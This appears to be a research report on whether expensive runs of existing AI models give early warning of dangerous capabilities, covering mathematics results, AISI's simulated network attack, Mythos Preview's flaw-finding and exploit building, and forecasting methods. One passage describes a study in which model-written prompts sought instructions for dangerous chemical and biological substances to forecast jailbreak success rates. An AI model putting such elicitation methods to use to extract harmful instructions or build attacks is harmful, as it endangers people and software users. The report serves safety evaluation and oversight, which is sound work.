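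Customers could not buy this ability for some time. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model with less computation available. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, too few for a fair score. The December result was an early sign of an ability that would take longer to become cheap and routine, but it came from a new model.

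### Olympiad problems

The race was much closer at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In July, an unreleased OpenAI model scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, the model had the usual two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and three former IMO winners graded its proofs. Scientific American described it as a general-purpose reasoning model. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026), a paper about the physics olympiad, reports that Google DeepMind also officially reached the gold standard, with an advanced version of Gemini in Deep Think mode.

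The public couldn't use either model at the time, but it could use Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025), which first appeared that same month, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro also solved five of the six problems with a scaffold that checks proofs and sends them back for repair. xAI's Grok-4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 each solved five with the same scaffold. Without it, Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. Those runs had also used extra computation to improve the answers, so for these models it mattered a great deal how the computation was used.

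This is unusually good evidence of what an existing model could do, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 both came out before the contest and so can't have learned the solutions in training. Anyone with the right scaffold and a public model could have won gold on the day of the contest. But the first known successes came from new models, and by the time the scaffold results appeared, people knew that an AI system could solve five of the problems.

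### Open problems in mathematics

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI maths release* that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems and produced results on 372 of them, nearly always from a single prompt to a single agent. According to the count in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI presents 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and has solved special cases of another 27%. Complete machine-checkable proofs accompany 42%. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others.

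The average result took about as much computation as ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive consumer plan, uses in three hours of thinking. Leech and colleagues put this very roughly at 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. That is 15 to 300 times the 64,000 tokens that tests typically allow for an exam question, so it counts as extended reasoning with hardly any scaffold, though a subscriber might consider it an ordinary afternoon's use. These figures exclude failed attempts. If those cost as much as successful ones, OpenAI paid for almost 11 runs per result, or roughly $1,100 to $11,000.

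Other results from 2026 also came from new models. In February, OpenAI entered an internal model in First Proof, a set of ten research problems. In *First Proof submissions*, OpenAI says it thinks at least five of the model's attempts are probably correct. The model solved two problems early and at least three more as its training continued, so the later proofs came from training rather than from a larger reasoning budget on a finished model. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a central conjecture about a question that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, this was also a new general-purpose reasoning model, not a system built to search for proofs.

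In August, an internal version of Astra produced ten more results before its release. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. The wording suggests $2,000 for all ten together, but the programmer Simon Willison took it to mean $2,000 each. On his blog, Willison (2026) also pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

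New models therefore solved these problems first, but it is unclear whether a new model was necessary. A public model might have produced some of the results in the spring if somebody had paid for thousands of attempts. An older model making many attempts would probably have had its best chance with counterexamples, which make up about a fifth of the 372 results and are often hard to find but easy to check.

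### A simulated attack on a network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has run a better comparison, because it gave older and newer models the same large budget. It tested them on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step network attack that AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Anthropic had announced the model on April 7 and at first gave it only to selected partners.

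Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Six earlier models had made 40 attempts with the same limit, and none had finished. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average, while Mythos completed 22. With only ten attempts per model, Opus 4.6 might have finished eventually, since a model with a true success rate of 20% would fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time ($0.8^{10}$). But 40 failures would be very unlikely if each attempt had even a 10% chance of success ($0.9^{40} \approx 1.5\%$), and the gap in completed steps also suggests that the earlier models were less capable than Mythos.

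The large budget was still necessary. No model AISI tested finished the exercise with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. So the ability first appeared through extended reasoning, but in a new model.

Cost did not hold the older models back. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which covers shorter exercises, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average and never more than $60. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when AISI raised the limit from 10 to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less from the higher limit than newer ones did, and McFadyen and colleagues later found the same on a wider range of tests.

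Within weeks, AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second exercise, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. AISI notes in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that big jumps don't always require a new model release. Because both versions were called "Mythos Preview", a reader could mistake this improvement for the effect of more reasoning in an existing model.

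### Finding flaws and exploiting them

The public argument about Mythos was mostly about real software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. If older models could have done this too, Anthropic had less reason to restrict access to Mythos. Whether they could have depends on whether the task is finding a flaw or turning it into a working attack.

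Public models with an expert scaffold had found serious flaws before Mythos, including old, well-hidden ones. AISLE, a security company, has run its own system on widely used software since mid-2025, using models from several companies. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Stanislav Fort, counts more than 180 externally validated flaws in over 30 projects, including some in the encryption library OpenSSL that were more than 25 years old. AISLE sells this system and so has a reason to praise it, but the software's maintainers confirmed these flaws, and AISLE was already finding them months before Mythos existed.

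Mythos didn't find more flaws than other systems in every test, either. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, by a security tester, collects evidence on both sides. Mythos found one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, and Fort replied in the comments that AISLE then found six more in the corrected code. But in Firefox, Mythos accounted for 271 of the 423 security flaws that the developers fixed in April 2026, more than they had fixed in the previous 15 months. In Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, which tested one class of access-control flaw, Mythos ranked 15th of 17 set-ups by the share of known flaws it found. A Claude model from the previous generation found 69% more. Semgrep, which also sells tools for finding flaws, scored Mythos by a different method from the rest, so the exact ranking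 is unreliable.

Mythos stands out much more at building working attacks. When Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 flaws in Firefox to exploit, the model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. In a separate test on about a thousand open-source projects, each model got one run at each of roughly 7,000 starting points. Mythos took full control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 took full control of none. The ExploitBench results in the essay are similar. Mythos reached the most severe outcome on 16 to 18 of 41 browser flaws, and GPT-5.5, which came out shortly after Mythos, did so on one or two.

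The two early successes by Opus 4.6 matter for the forecast because anyone who set the threshold at a single success would have seen the ability in that model, given several hundred attempts, before Mythos made it routine. Only a month earlier, Carlini and colleagues had accurately written that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, but a reader could easily have missed what a success rate of perhaps half a percent implied. The warning period was short, and Opus 4.6 was itself a recent model.

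The clearest success for an existing model came in late July 2026, when Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, then more than three months old, had found weaknesses in cryptography. According to Willison, Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens and prompted the model to do proper research rather than look for easy findings. This is close to what the forecast describes, which is a dangerous ability, an existing model, a very large budget and a report of the result. However, few outsiders could have made the same discovery because Anthropic controlled access to the model.

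### Trying older models after a new one has succeeded

People who try to replicate a result already know things that the first team had to discover. They know that the task is possible, roughly where to look and often what kind of answer to expect. But the chance that an older model would have given early warning is

$$P(\text{warning}) = P(\text{somebody tries}) \times P(\text{success without hints}) \times P(\text{somebody recognizes it}).$$

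A replication usually measures the chance of success with hints, which can be far higher than any of these.

The first replications of Mythos's findings had this problem. Fort took the code containing two of the flaws, gave it to small, cheap models with some context, and asked whether it was secure. All eight models spotted the simpler flaw, in FreeBSD. One recovered all of the subtler OpenBSD flaw, and another recovered part of it. Fort acknowledged that this did not test whether the models could find the flaws on their own in a large program, but many people who cited the result left that out. The security tester's essay adds that the prompt for the OpenBSD flaw directed the models to the operation that caused it.

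A model that always reports a flaw would also have passed. After a reader pointed this out, Fort gave six models both the original and the corrected FreeBSD code, three times each. All six reported the flaw in the original code every time. Three of them also reported a flaw in the corrected code every time, so their answers did not distinguish faulty code from sound code. A fourth reported a flaw in the corrected code twice. Only gpt-oss-120b was right in every run.

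Such false alarms are harmless when there is one function to check, but FreeBSD's core contains about 35,000 files. If a model wrongly flagged just 1% of them, somebody would have to sort through 350 false reports to find one real flaw. The people who replicated the finding didn't have to do this, because Mythos had already identified the file.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) gave models less help. It provided three flagship models and two open ones with the whole file and asked them to look for flaws, much as Mythos had been asked. None found either flaw without extremely revealing hints. This seems to be strong evidence that the older models lacked the capability, but the study tested them only with a general-purpose scaffold.

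Fort then built a simple scanner for this kind of work in *System Over Model*. One small model describes each file, searches it for common types of flaw and reviews its own findings several times. Given the whole file, gpt-oss-120b found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs and never reported it in the corrected code. The smaller gpt-oss-20b had raised a false alarm every time in the earlier test. With the scanner it raised none, but it missed the real flaw in one of three runs. So a suitable scaffold can make up for much of what Semgrep found missing. Fort didn't report finding the harder OpenBSD flaw this way.

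The scanner's new discoveries are better evidence than its success with the old flaw, because nobody could have given it hints about unknown bugs. Fort ran GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time, over all 35,000 files. Hundreds of candidates passed its own review, and people with stronger AI assistants examined the best 30 to 40. Several were real bugs that nobody had reported. FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed one, and their security team began investigating a memory flaw about 26 years old. That weekend's work, including the scan of a second operating system, cost less than $100 in model fees. Mythos may still have found these bugs first, because Anthropic had at that point disclosed less than 1% of what Mythos had found.

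Hindsight also makes discoveries seem cheap. The run in which Mythos found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but it was one of a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Repeating only the successful run would cost about one four-hundredth as much. Carlini and colleagues say the $50 figure makes sense only with full hindsight. Hindsight also makes the October mathematics results easier to repeat. Anyone testing an older model can now choose from the 372 problems with results instead of the original 4,000, and a model with a search tool can find the proofs online.

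Publication also introduces bias, because companies with rival products gain from showing that public models can do the same thing. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* covers flaws in five pieces of software and concludes that the capabilities are already publicly available. Semgrep's *Mythos* says that sellers of security tools made similar claims after Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL. It argues that such claims mean little without false-alarm rates and some evidence that the method works elsewhere.

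The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Once a new model succeeds easily, few people will spend weeks building a scaffold for its predecessor, so the old model's ability may never be discovered. AISI never gave GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 3.7 more than 10 million tokens on The Last Ones. It had little reason to, but their failure doesn't show what they would have done with ten times as much. The scaffold that worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro at the IMO shows how much a model's usual score can understate what it can do.

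Records kept before the new model arrived avoid both problems. Epoch AI had tracked every problem that any model had solved in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which then had 48 problems. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that earlier models had solved 13 between them, although none had scored above 19%, or nine problems. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15, six more than the best earlier model. Only four of the 15 had never been solved before, and GPT-5.2 Pro missed two that earlier models had solved. Some of what looks like progress from one model to the next is a new model doing reliably what older ones did occasionally.

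Epoch AI has since started collecting evidence on problems that nobody has solved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 problems that were open in August 2026, which AI systems have to settle within a fixed budget. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes tests on a separate set of open problems, with four runs per problem, each with a million tokens of output, around the time a leading model comes out. Tests like these can show that a new model was the first to solve a problem on a modest budget. To show that an older model would have solved it on a large budget, somebody also has to rerun the older models with more computation while the problems are still open. Epoch AI plans some experiments of that kind, using methods from recent AI discoveries.

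### Biology

In biology, there is no clear first success that we could date. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 as a precaution, but this doesn't show when a model first gave useful help, how much reasoning that took, or whether an older model could have done the same with more reasoning. Direct evidence would require comparing what people achieve in a laboratory when helped by different models, which is slow and, for the most dangerous work, unacceptable.

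The closest measurements come from medicine, where every model that AISI tested on HealthBench stopped improving within the standard budget, according to The Decoder. AISI found that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, and barely at all where feedback is missing or late. If the same is true of advice on laboratory work, a large budget would give existing models little or no head start, and a new ability might first appear in a new model at its ordinary settings. But answering health questions is very different from planning an experiment, so this is only weak evidence.

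### The cases compared

The verdicts below go by the first known success. They don't settle whether an earlier model could have succeeded with more effort.

| Capability | First known success | Budget and scaffold | Earlier models on a large budget | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on ARC-AGI-1 | June 2024, GPT-4o | Thousands of programs per puzzle | Not known | Existing model first |
| 85% on ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024, o3 preview | 1,024 attempts per puzzle | GPT-4o reached about 50% | New model on a large budget first |
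| IMO gold | July 2025, unreleased models | Hours of reasoning; no tools for OpenAI's model | Gemini 2.5 Pro matched it the same month | New model on a large budget first |
| Flaws over 25 years old in OpenSSL | From mid-2025, various models | AISLE's specialist scaffold | Not known | Existing model first |
| Working Firefox exploits | Early 2026, Opus 4.6 | Two successes in several hundred attempts | Not known | New model on a large budget first |
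| The OpenBSD flaw | Early 2026, Mythos Preview | About 1,000 runs, simple scaffold | Only tests after the fact | New model on a large budget first |
| Full control of patched open-source programs | Early 2026, Mythos Preview | One run per starting point | Older models got the same small budget | New model on an ordinary budget first |
| 32-step network attack | April 2026, Mythos Preview | Up to 100 million tokens, simple scaffold | 40 attempts by six models, all failed | New model on a large budget first |
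| Weaknesses in cryptography | July 2026, Mythos Preview | $100,000 of tokens | Not known | Existing model first |
| 372 mathematics results | October 2026, unreleased model | About three hours of computation, usually one prompt | Not known | New model on a large budget first |
| Help with biological weapons | Not known | Not known | Not known | Cannot be told |

The share of rows with each verdict doesn't estimate how often that verdict will apply to future capabilities, because the rows are not independent (four involve Mythos Preview) and the list favors results that somebody chose to announce. The column on earlier models is probably the most important, but only one row describes a test in which somebody gave several older models the same large budget without hints and published the failures.

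Capabilities appeared first on existing models in tasks where people could easily check the results. A program can test a candidate rule on a puzzle's example grids, and maintainers can confirm a flaw in their own software. This fits the exchange rates for run-time computation, which are also better for older models when results are easy to check. The network attack gives much less feedback along the way, and even 100 million tokens were not enough for the older models.

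The existing models whose ages are known were also new. GPT-4o was about a month old when Greenblatt used it on the puzzles, and Mythos Preview was less than four months old when Anthropic announced the weaknesses in cryptography. An overseer who wants early warning from existing models would therefore do best to examine the newest ones in the first few months after their release.

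## Can expensive runs of today's models forecast what later models will do?

New models achieved most of the first successes described in the last section, but nearly always on a large budget. If abilities tend to be expensive when they first appear and cheap later, an overseer can still get a warning by running today's best model at great expense. Those runs would preview what an ordinary model will do in a year or two.

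According to Epoch AI's records, earlier models had solved 13 problems between them on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those and four that no earlier model had solved. A forecast that it would solve just those 13 would therefore have been wrong about two of them and missed about a quarter of the problems it solved.

Software tasks show a similar pattern over time. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems, and a model solves a problem if its code passes tests the model hasn't seen. In early 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored about 33% with a simple scaffold in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), and 62% with the best public scaffold. GPT-5, released that August, scored 69% with a minimal scaffold (Vals AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). So an existing model with an elaborate scaffold had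 performed roughly as well as a new model would several months later with a minimal one.

Such previews are easy to find in hindsight, but a forecaster has to identify them in advance and predict when the ability will become routine.

### Measuring very rare successes

Claude Opus 4.6 built two working Firefox exploits in several hundred attempts shortly before Mythos Preview did so routinely. A test with ten attempts would probably have shown nothing. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PassUntil, a method for measuring success rates far lower than Opus 4.6's. A model attempts a problem until an automatic check has accepted $r$ answers, where $r$ is 1 or 2. If this takes $K$ attempts, the estimated success rate is $r/K$. The paper capped attempts at 100,000 per problem.

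To find out whether such tiny rates predict anything, they trained two series of small language models, with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and used the smaller ones to predict how well the largest would do. They assumed that the success rate $p$ depends on the number of parameters $N$ as

$$p = e^{-cN^{-\alpha}},$$

where $c$ and $\alpha$ come from fitting the curve to the smaller models. Each time $N$ grows by a given factor, $-\ln p$ shrinks by a constant factor.

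Suppose that a model's success rate $p$ is 1 in 10,000, and that $-\ln p$ falls by 30% each time the model's size triples. The next four models, each three times the size of the one before, will succeed in 0.16%, 1.1%, 4.2% and 11% of attempts. If a tester gives each model one attempt at each of 100 problems, the original model and the next one will probably score zero, and the ability will seem to appear suddenly in later models. With enough attempts, the tester can measure the improvement from the first model onward.

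The table compares the predictions with the largest model's actual success rates.

| Test | Predicted | Actual | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), first series | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.402% | 4.279% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding, second series | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie (guessing film titles), second series | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

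The paper's headline figure of 0.05% is the best of the four, though even the worst would be good enough for most purposes. The bigger limitation is that the predictions were short-range. The largest model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest, and about 2.6 times the training computation. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that training computation for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, this would be a forecast about seven months ahead.

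The most accurate predictions also relied on knowing the answers. When small models failed a problem too often to give a usable success rate, Hu and colleagues measured the probability the models assigned to a known correct answer. This method can't be used for undiscovered software flaws, because the correct answer isn't known yet.

Some abilities grew faster than the formula allows. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which a model has to pick up an unnatural pattern from a few examples. On five of them, progress sped up as models grew. On the other three, some of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. One possible explanation is that a model can have several ways of doing a task. The one that works best in a small model may improve slowly as models grow, while another starts out worse but eventually overtakes it. A forecast based on small models would then track the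 slower method and predict the ability too late. A curve that combined two such methods fitted the data better, but it also had more adjustable numbers, and Hu and colleagues call their check of this explanation superficial.

Tasks with several steps can have the opposite problem. Hu and colleagues prove that if success at each step follows the formula, progress on the whole task slows as the hardest step comes to dominate. Extrapolating from early progress on a long cyberattack could therefore predict success earlier than it happens.

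Cost also restricts the method to short tasks. If one attempt at AISI's network attack costs $1,000, then 100,000 attempts would cost $100 million. A tester could save most of this by splitting the attack into stages and starting the model at the beginning of each one. If there are five stages and the model passes each 20% of the time, it will complete the whole attack in about 0.03% of attempts ($0.2^5$). A hundred attempts per stage would be enough for a fair estimate of that rate, whereas a hundred attempts at the whole attack would almost certainly all fail. But the staged estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that a model does as well when continuing from its own messy work as it does from a clean start.

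### Training a weaker model for the task

Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of a particular task, can bring out an ability in a model that would otherwise be too weak to show it. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used this to predict when stronger models would show the ability without fine-tuning. (This is not the paper on run-time computation that Gwern criticized.)

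They worked with partly trained versions of OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. On four standard tests, the 3-billion-parameter versions did little better than chance when they only had a few examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning moved the point at which models began to improve toward weaker models, and more fine-tuning data moved it further. Snell and colleagues described this point by a model's loss $E$, which measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, and fitted

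$$E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C,$$

where $D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples. They then followed the curve back to the handful of examples that a prompt contains. The result is the loss at which a model should start to show the ability without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues predicted this point accurately on all four tests using only the 3-billion-parameter versions. They then left out the stronger of these versions to see how far ahead the method works. On MMLU and GSM8K, it worked from models with about a quarter of the necessary training computation, but on CommonsenseQA (commonsense questions) and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical), it needed models with about half. With training computation growing fivefold a year, that gives a warning of 5 to 11 months. They note that OpenAI reported predicting some of GPT-4's abilities from models with a thousandth of the computation,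 but smaller models already showed those abilities.

They also tried a harder case, the APPS programming problems, of which the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 solved 0.16%. They predicted that the ability would appear at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this because the 70-billion-parameter model was the largest Llama 2.

If fine-tuning brings out an ability in an existing model, that is already a warning, because an attacker with the model's weights could do the same. But the tester needs training examples, often a few hundred. These are easy to find for a programming test, but for work on a pathogen, somebody would have to write several hundred correct solutions and train a model on them, which would create the danger the test was supposed to warn about. Snell and colleagues also expect fine-tuning to help less with agents that have to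 combine many skills, and the most worrying tasks mostly require this.

### From a small test to a large number of users

A rare behavior can also become a practical problem when many more people start using an existing model. A developer may test a model on a thousand prompts and then release it to users who send billions.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, studied how to predict which behaviors a larger number of prompts will bring out. They estimated each prompt's probability $p$ of getting a harmful answer, even when the model nearly always refuses. The formula for repeated attempts assumes a single success rate, but the rate varies enormously between prompts, and much of the danger comes from the few that work best. They found that $-\ln p$ for the best prompt in a set of $n$ tends to fall by a constant factor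 each time $n$ grows tenfold. Hu and colleagues used the same curve, with model size in place of the number of prompts.

For example, suppose the best of 100 prompts works once in a million attempts and the best of 1,000 works once in 10,000 attempts. The best of 10,000 prompts should then work about 0.2% of the time, and the best of 100,000 about 1.7%.

In the main experiment, researchers had a version of Claude write prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to predict the success rate of the best prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true rate 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. However, the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten), so some predictions must have been very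 far off.

They also asked whether it is better, on the same budget, to get many prompts from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. Their forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. The forecasts are useful, but these results also suggest that it is hard to tell from a small test whether a weaker model with more attempts will do better than a stronger one with fewer.

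In all these experiments, the later prompts came from the same source as the earlier ones, but real attackers change their prompts when they see what works. The method also predicts only what one model will do at a larger scale, so it helps with existing models after release but doesn't predict what the next model will be able to do.

### A forecast that has come due

Pimpale and colleagues made forecasts in early 2025 that can now be compared with results. They tried six ways of predicting a test score from a model's release date or training computation, and checked them by hiding the later results of 38 models. For their forecasts, they chose the method that uses the release date to predict a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and then uses that rating to predict the test score. When they checked it on leading models, its typical error was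 9.5 percentage points.

The paper made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. The low-elicitation forecast used results from the paper's own simple scaffold, with at most 50 messages and 2 million tokens per task. The high-elicitation forecast also included the best public results with any scaffold.

The SWE-bench Verified comparison uses the best scores known in February 2026. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) lists every model's results with the same simple agent, and the best reported score comes from *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026).

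| Set-up | Forecast for January 2026 | Best score by February 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple scaffold | 54% | 76.8% | 23 points too low |
| Best reported | 87% | 80.9% | 6 points too high |

The high forecast was about as accurate as the earlier checks had suggested, but the low one was far off. Pimpale and colleagues had expected a good scaffold to add 33 points, but it added about 4. They had warned that their method did not account for the new reasoning models, which can use a lot of computation without an elaborate scaffold. Developers had in effect trained the models to do much of the scaffold's work.

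The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports a similar change on a related test. OpenAI's coding scaffold beat a plain command line by 25 points with GPT-5 but by only 4 with GPT-5.4. It still added about 15 points for the small GPT-5.4-nano, so the scaffold seems to matter less mainly for the strongest models.

The low forecast, for the simple scaffold, put a score of 90% in January 2028, but ten models had passed that level with a minimal scaffold by September 2026, according to Vals AI. The high forecast put 90% around March 2026, with a range from October 2025 to September 2027. Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026, according to Inside Job's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a list of published results. The expensive runs of early 2025 were therefore a much better guide to 2026 than the cheap ones, even to what models could do in cheap runs.

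Flaws in the benchmark make the comparison less clear than it looks. OpenAI examined 138 problems that o3 didn't solve consistently and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Many had tests that rejected correct code, for example because it didn't use a function name that the problem never mentioned. Those 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that relied only on writing good code might have struggled to score much above 84%. The high forecast may have missed because scores had little room left to rise.

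Later scores, by contrast, can overstate ability, because every leading model that OpenAI checked could recall some of the problems or their published solutions from training. Claude Opus 5 reached 97% in September 2026, so it failed only 15 problems and must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. Memory probably accounts for some of that score. A forecast of test scores can therefore come true even if the models are less able than forecast.

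Pimpale and colleagues also forecast performance on two tests more closely related to dangerous abilities. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, they expected scores of 55% with low elicitation and 66% with high elicitation by January 2026. On RE-Bench, which covers AI research engineering, they expected agents to match human experts around December 2026, with a range from August 2025 to May 2033. A range of nearly eight years is little help in deciding when safeguards must be ready.

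### How long the warning lasts

Price trends give a simpler way to estimate when an expensive ability will become ordinary. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) found that the cost of a given level of performance had fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The estimate covers five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. For each date, Roodman looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score with any model.

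If a result costs $B$ times the ordinary price today, and the price falls by a factor of $r$ each year, the result becomes ordinary after

$$W = \frac{\log B}{\log r}$$

years. At 13-fold a year, a result that costs 25 times the ordinary price becomes ordinary in about 15 months, and one that costs 1,000 times as much takes 2.7 years. Twenty-five times is roughly what it costs to make up for having a tenth of the training computation, at the less favorable of the exchange rates from Ruiloba Portilla's data.

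The rate of decline differs greatly between tasks, though. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500 but only 3.23-fold on problems from the 2024 AIME. It also cites an earlier Epoch AI finding that token prices fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

| Yearly fall in price | Where the figure comes from | Warning at 25 times the price | Warning at 1,000 times the price |
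|---|---|---|---|
| 3.23-fold | AIME 2024 | 2.7 years | 5.9 years |
| 13-fold | Epoch AI's average since 2023 | 15 months | 2.7 years |
| 24.5-fold | MATH-500 | 12 months | 2.2 years |
| 1,000-fold | Top of Epoch AI's earlier range | under 6 months | 12 months |

A planner who uses the average could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) give an example in which the cost fell faster than average. In January 2025, o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, calculates that the cost fell about 725-fold. The formula would have predicted 2.6 years for a fall of that size.

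That example comes from the same study as the 13-fold rate, so it isn't an independent test. SWE-bench Verified is a better one because it tests software engineering rather than mathematics, science or games. In the Vals AI results, Gemini 3 Flash scored 75% in December 2025 at $0.28 per task, the lowest cost at the time for any model at that level. The DeepSeek V4 Flash version of July 31, 2026 scored 88.8% for about $0.01. The formula gives 16 months for a 28-fold fall, or 14 to 19 months allowing for the rounding of the price to whole cents, but the fall took less than eight months.

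Cheap models probably catch up faster in coding than in most areas, because developers compete hard on coding and the models may have memorized some of the answers. Still, a company that had counted on 16 months would have had only half that time.

The formula also assumes that spending per task stays constant. If it doubles each year, the warning from a run at 25 times the price falls from 15 months to 12. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has recently doubled about every month. If all of that growth went into bigger budgets for the same tasks, the warning would fall to three and a half months. But much of it presumably goes into doing more tasks. Few others could sustain such growth for long, since Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity for running agents grew only 4.6-fold in a year.

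Some attackers may pass over the cheapest new model and wait for one with downloadable weights, so that no company can watch or block what they do. Epoch AI estimates that such models are 6 to 7 months behind the best closed ones on cybersecurity, which would lengthen the warning for these attacks. The extra warning won't be much longer than that, because Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that even the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier.

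### Where such forecasts fail

A model that never succeeds gives a forecaster almost nothing to extrapolate. After $n$ failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (at 95% confidence), so it takes about 300 failures to rule out a rate of 1%. Before Mythos Preview, models failed all 40 attempts at AISI's network attack, which was compatible with an average success rate anywhere from zero to 7%. The two ends of that range would have led to very different forecasts. The number of steps the models completed was more informative.

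The problem is worst for the hardest tasks. McFadyen and colleagues found that older models often failed on these even with the same large budget that was enough for a newer model. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a possible workaround, which is to find easier tasks on which success tends to correlate with later success on the hard task. But researchers have to choose those easier tasks using abilities that have already appeared, and a new dangerous ability may depend on something those tasks don't measure.

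New training methods can break any of these trends. Reasoning models exceeded the low forecast for SWE-bench Verified within a year. The forecasts for work without written reasoning were further off, since Astra passed the median forecast for 2028 in September 2026. Snell and colleagues warn that their predictions may not hold for models with a different design or models that learned from another model's output. Expensive runs show only what more computation can get from models trained with today's methods.

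Rare successes are also difficult to measure without a very reliable check. Suppose a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and the checker wrongly accepts one failure in 1,000. The measured success rate will be about 0.11%, which is 11 times too high, and it will rise only to about 0.12% if the model becomes twice as likely to succeed. Similarly, Hu and colleagues excluded multiple-choice questions because random guesses on four options succeed 25% of the time and hide small improvements. Jones and colleagues mostly counted an answer as harmful if it contained a particular sentence or keyword, which is easy to check but doesn't establish that the instructions would work.

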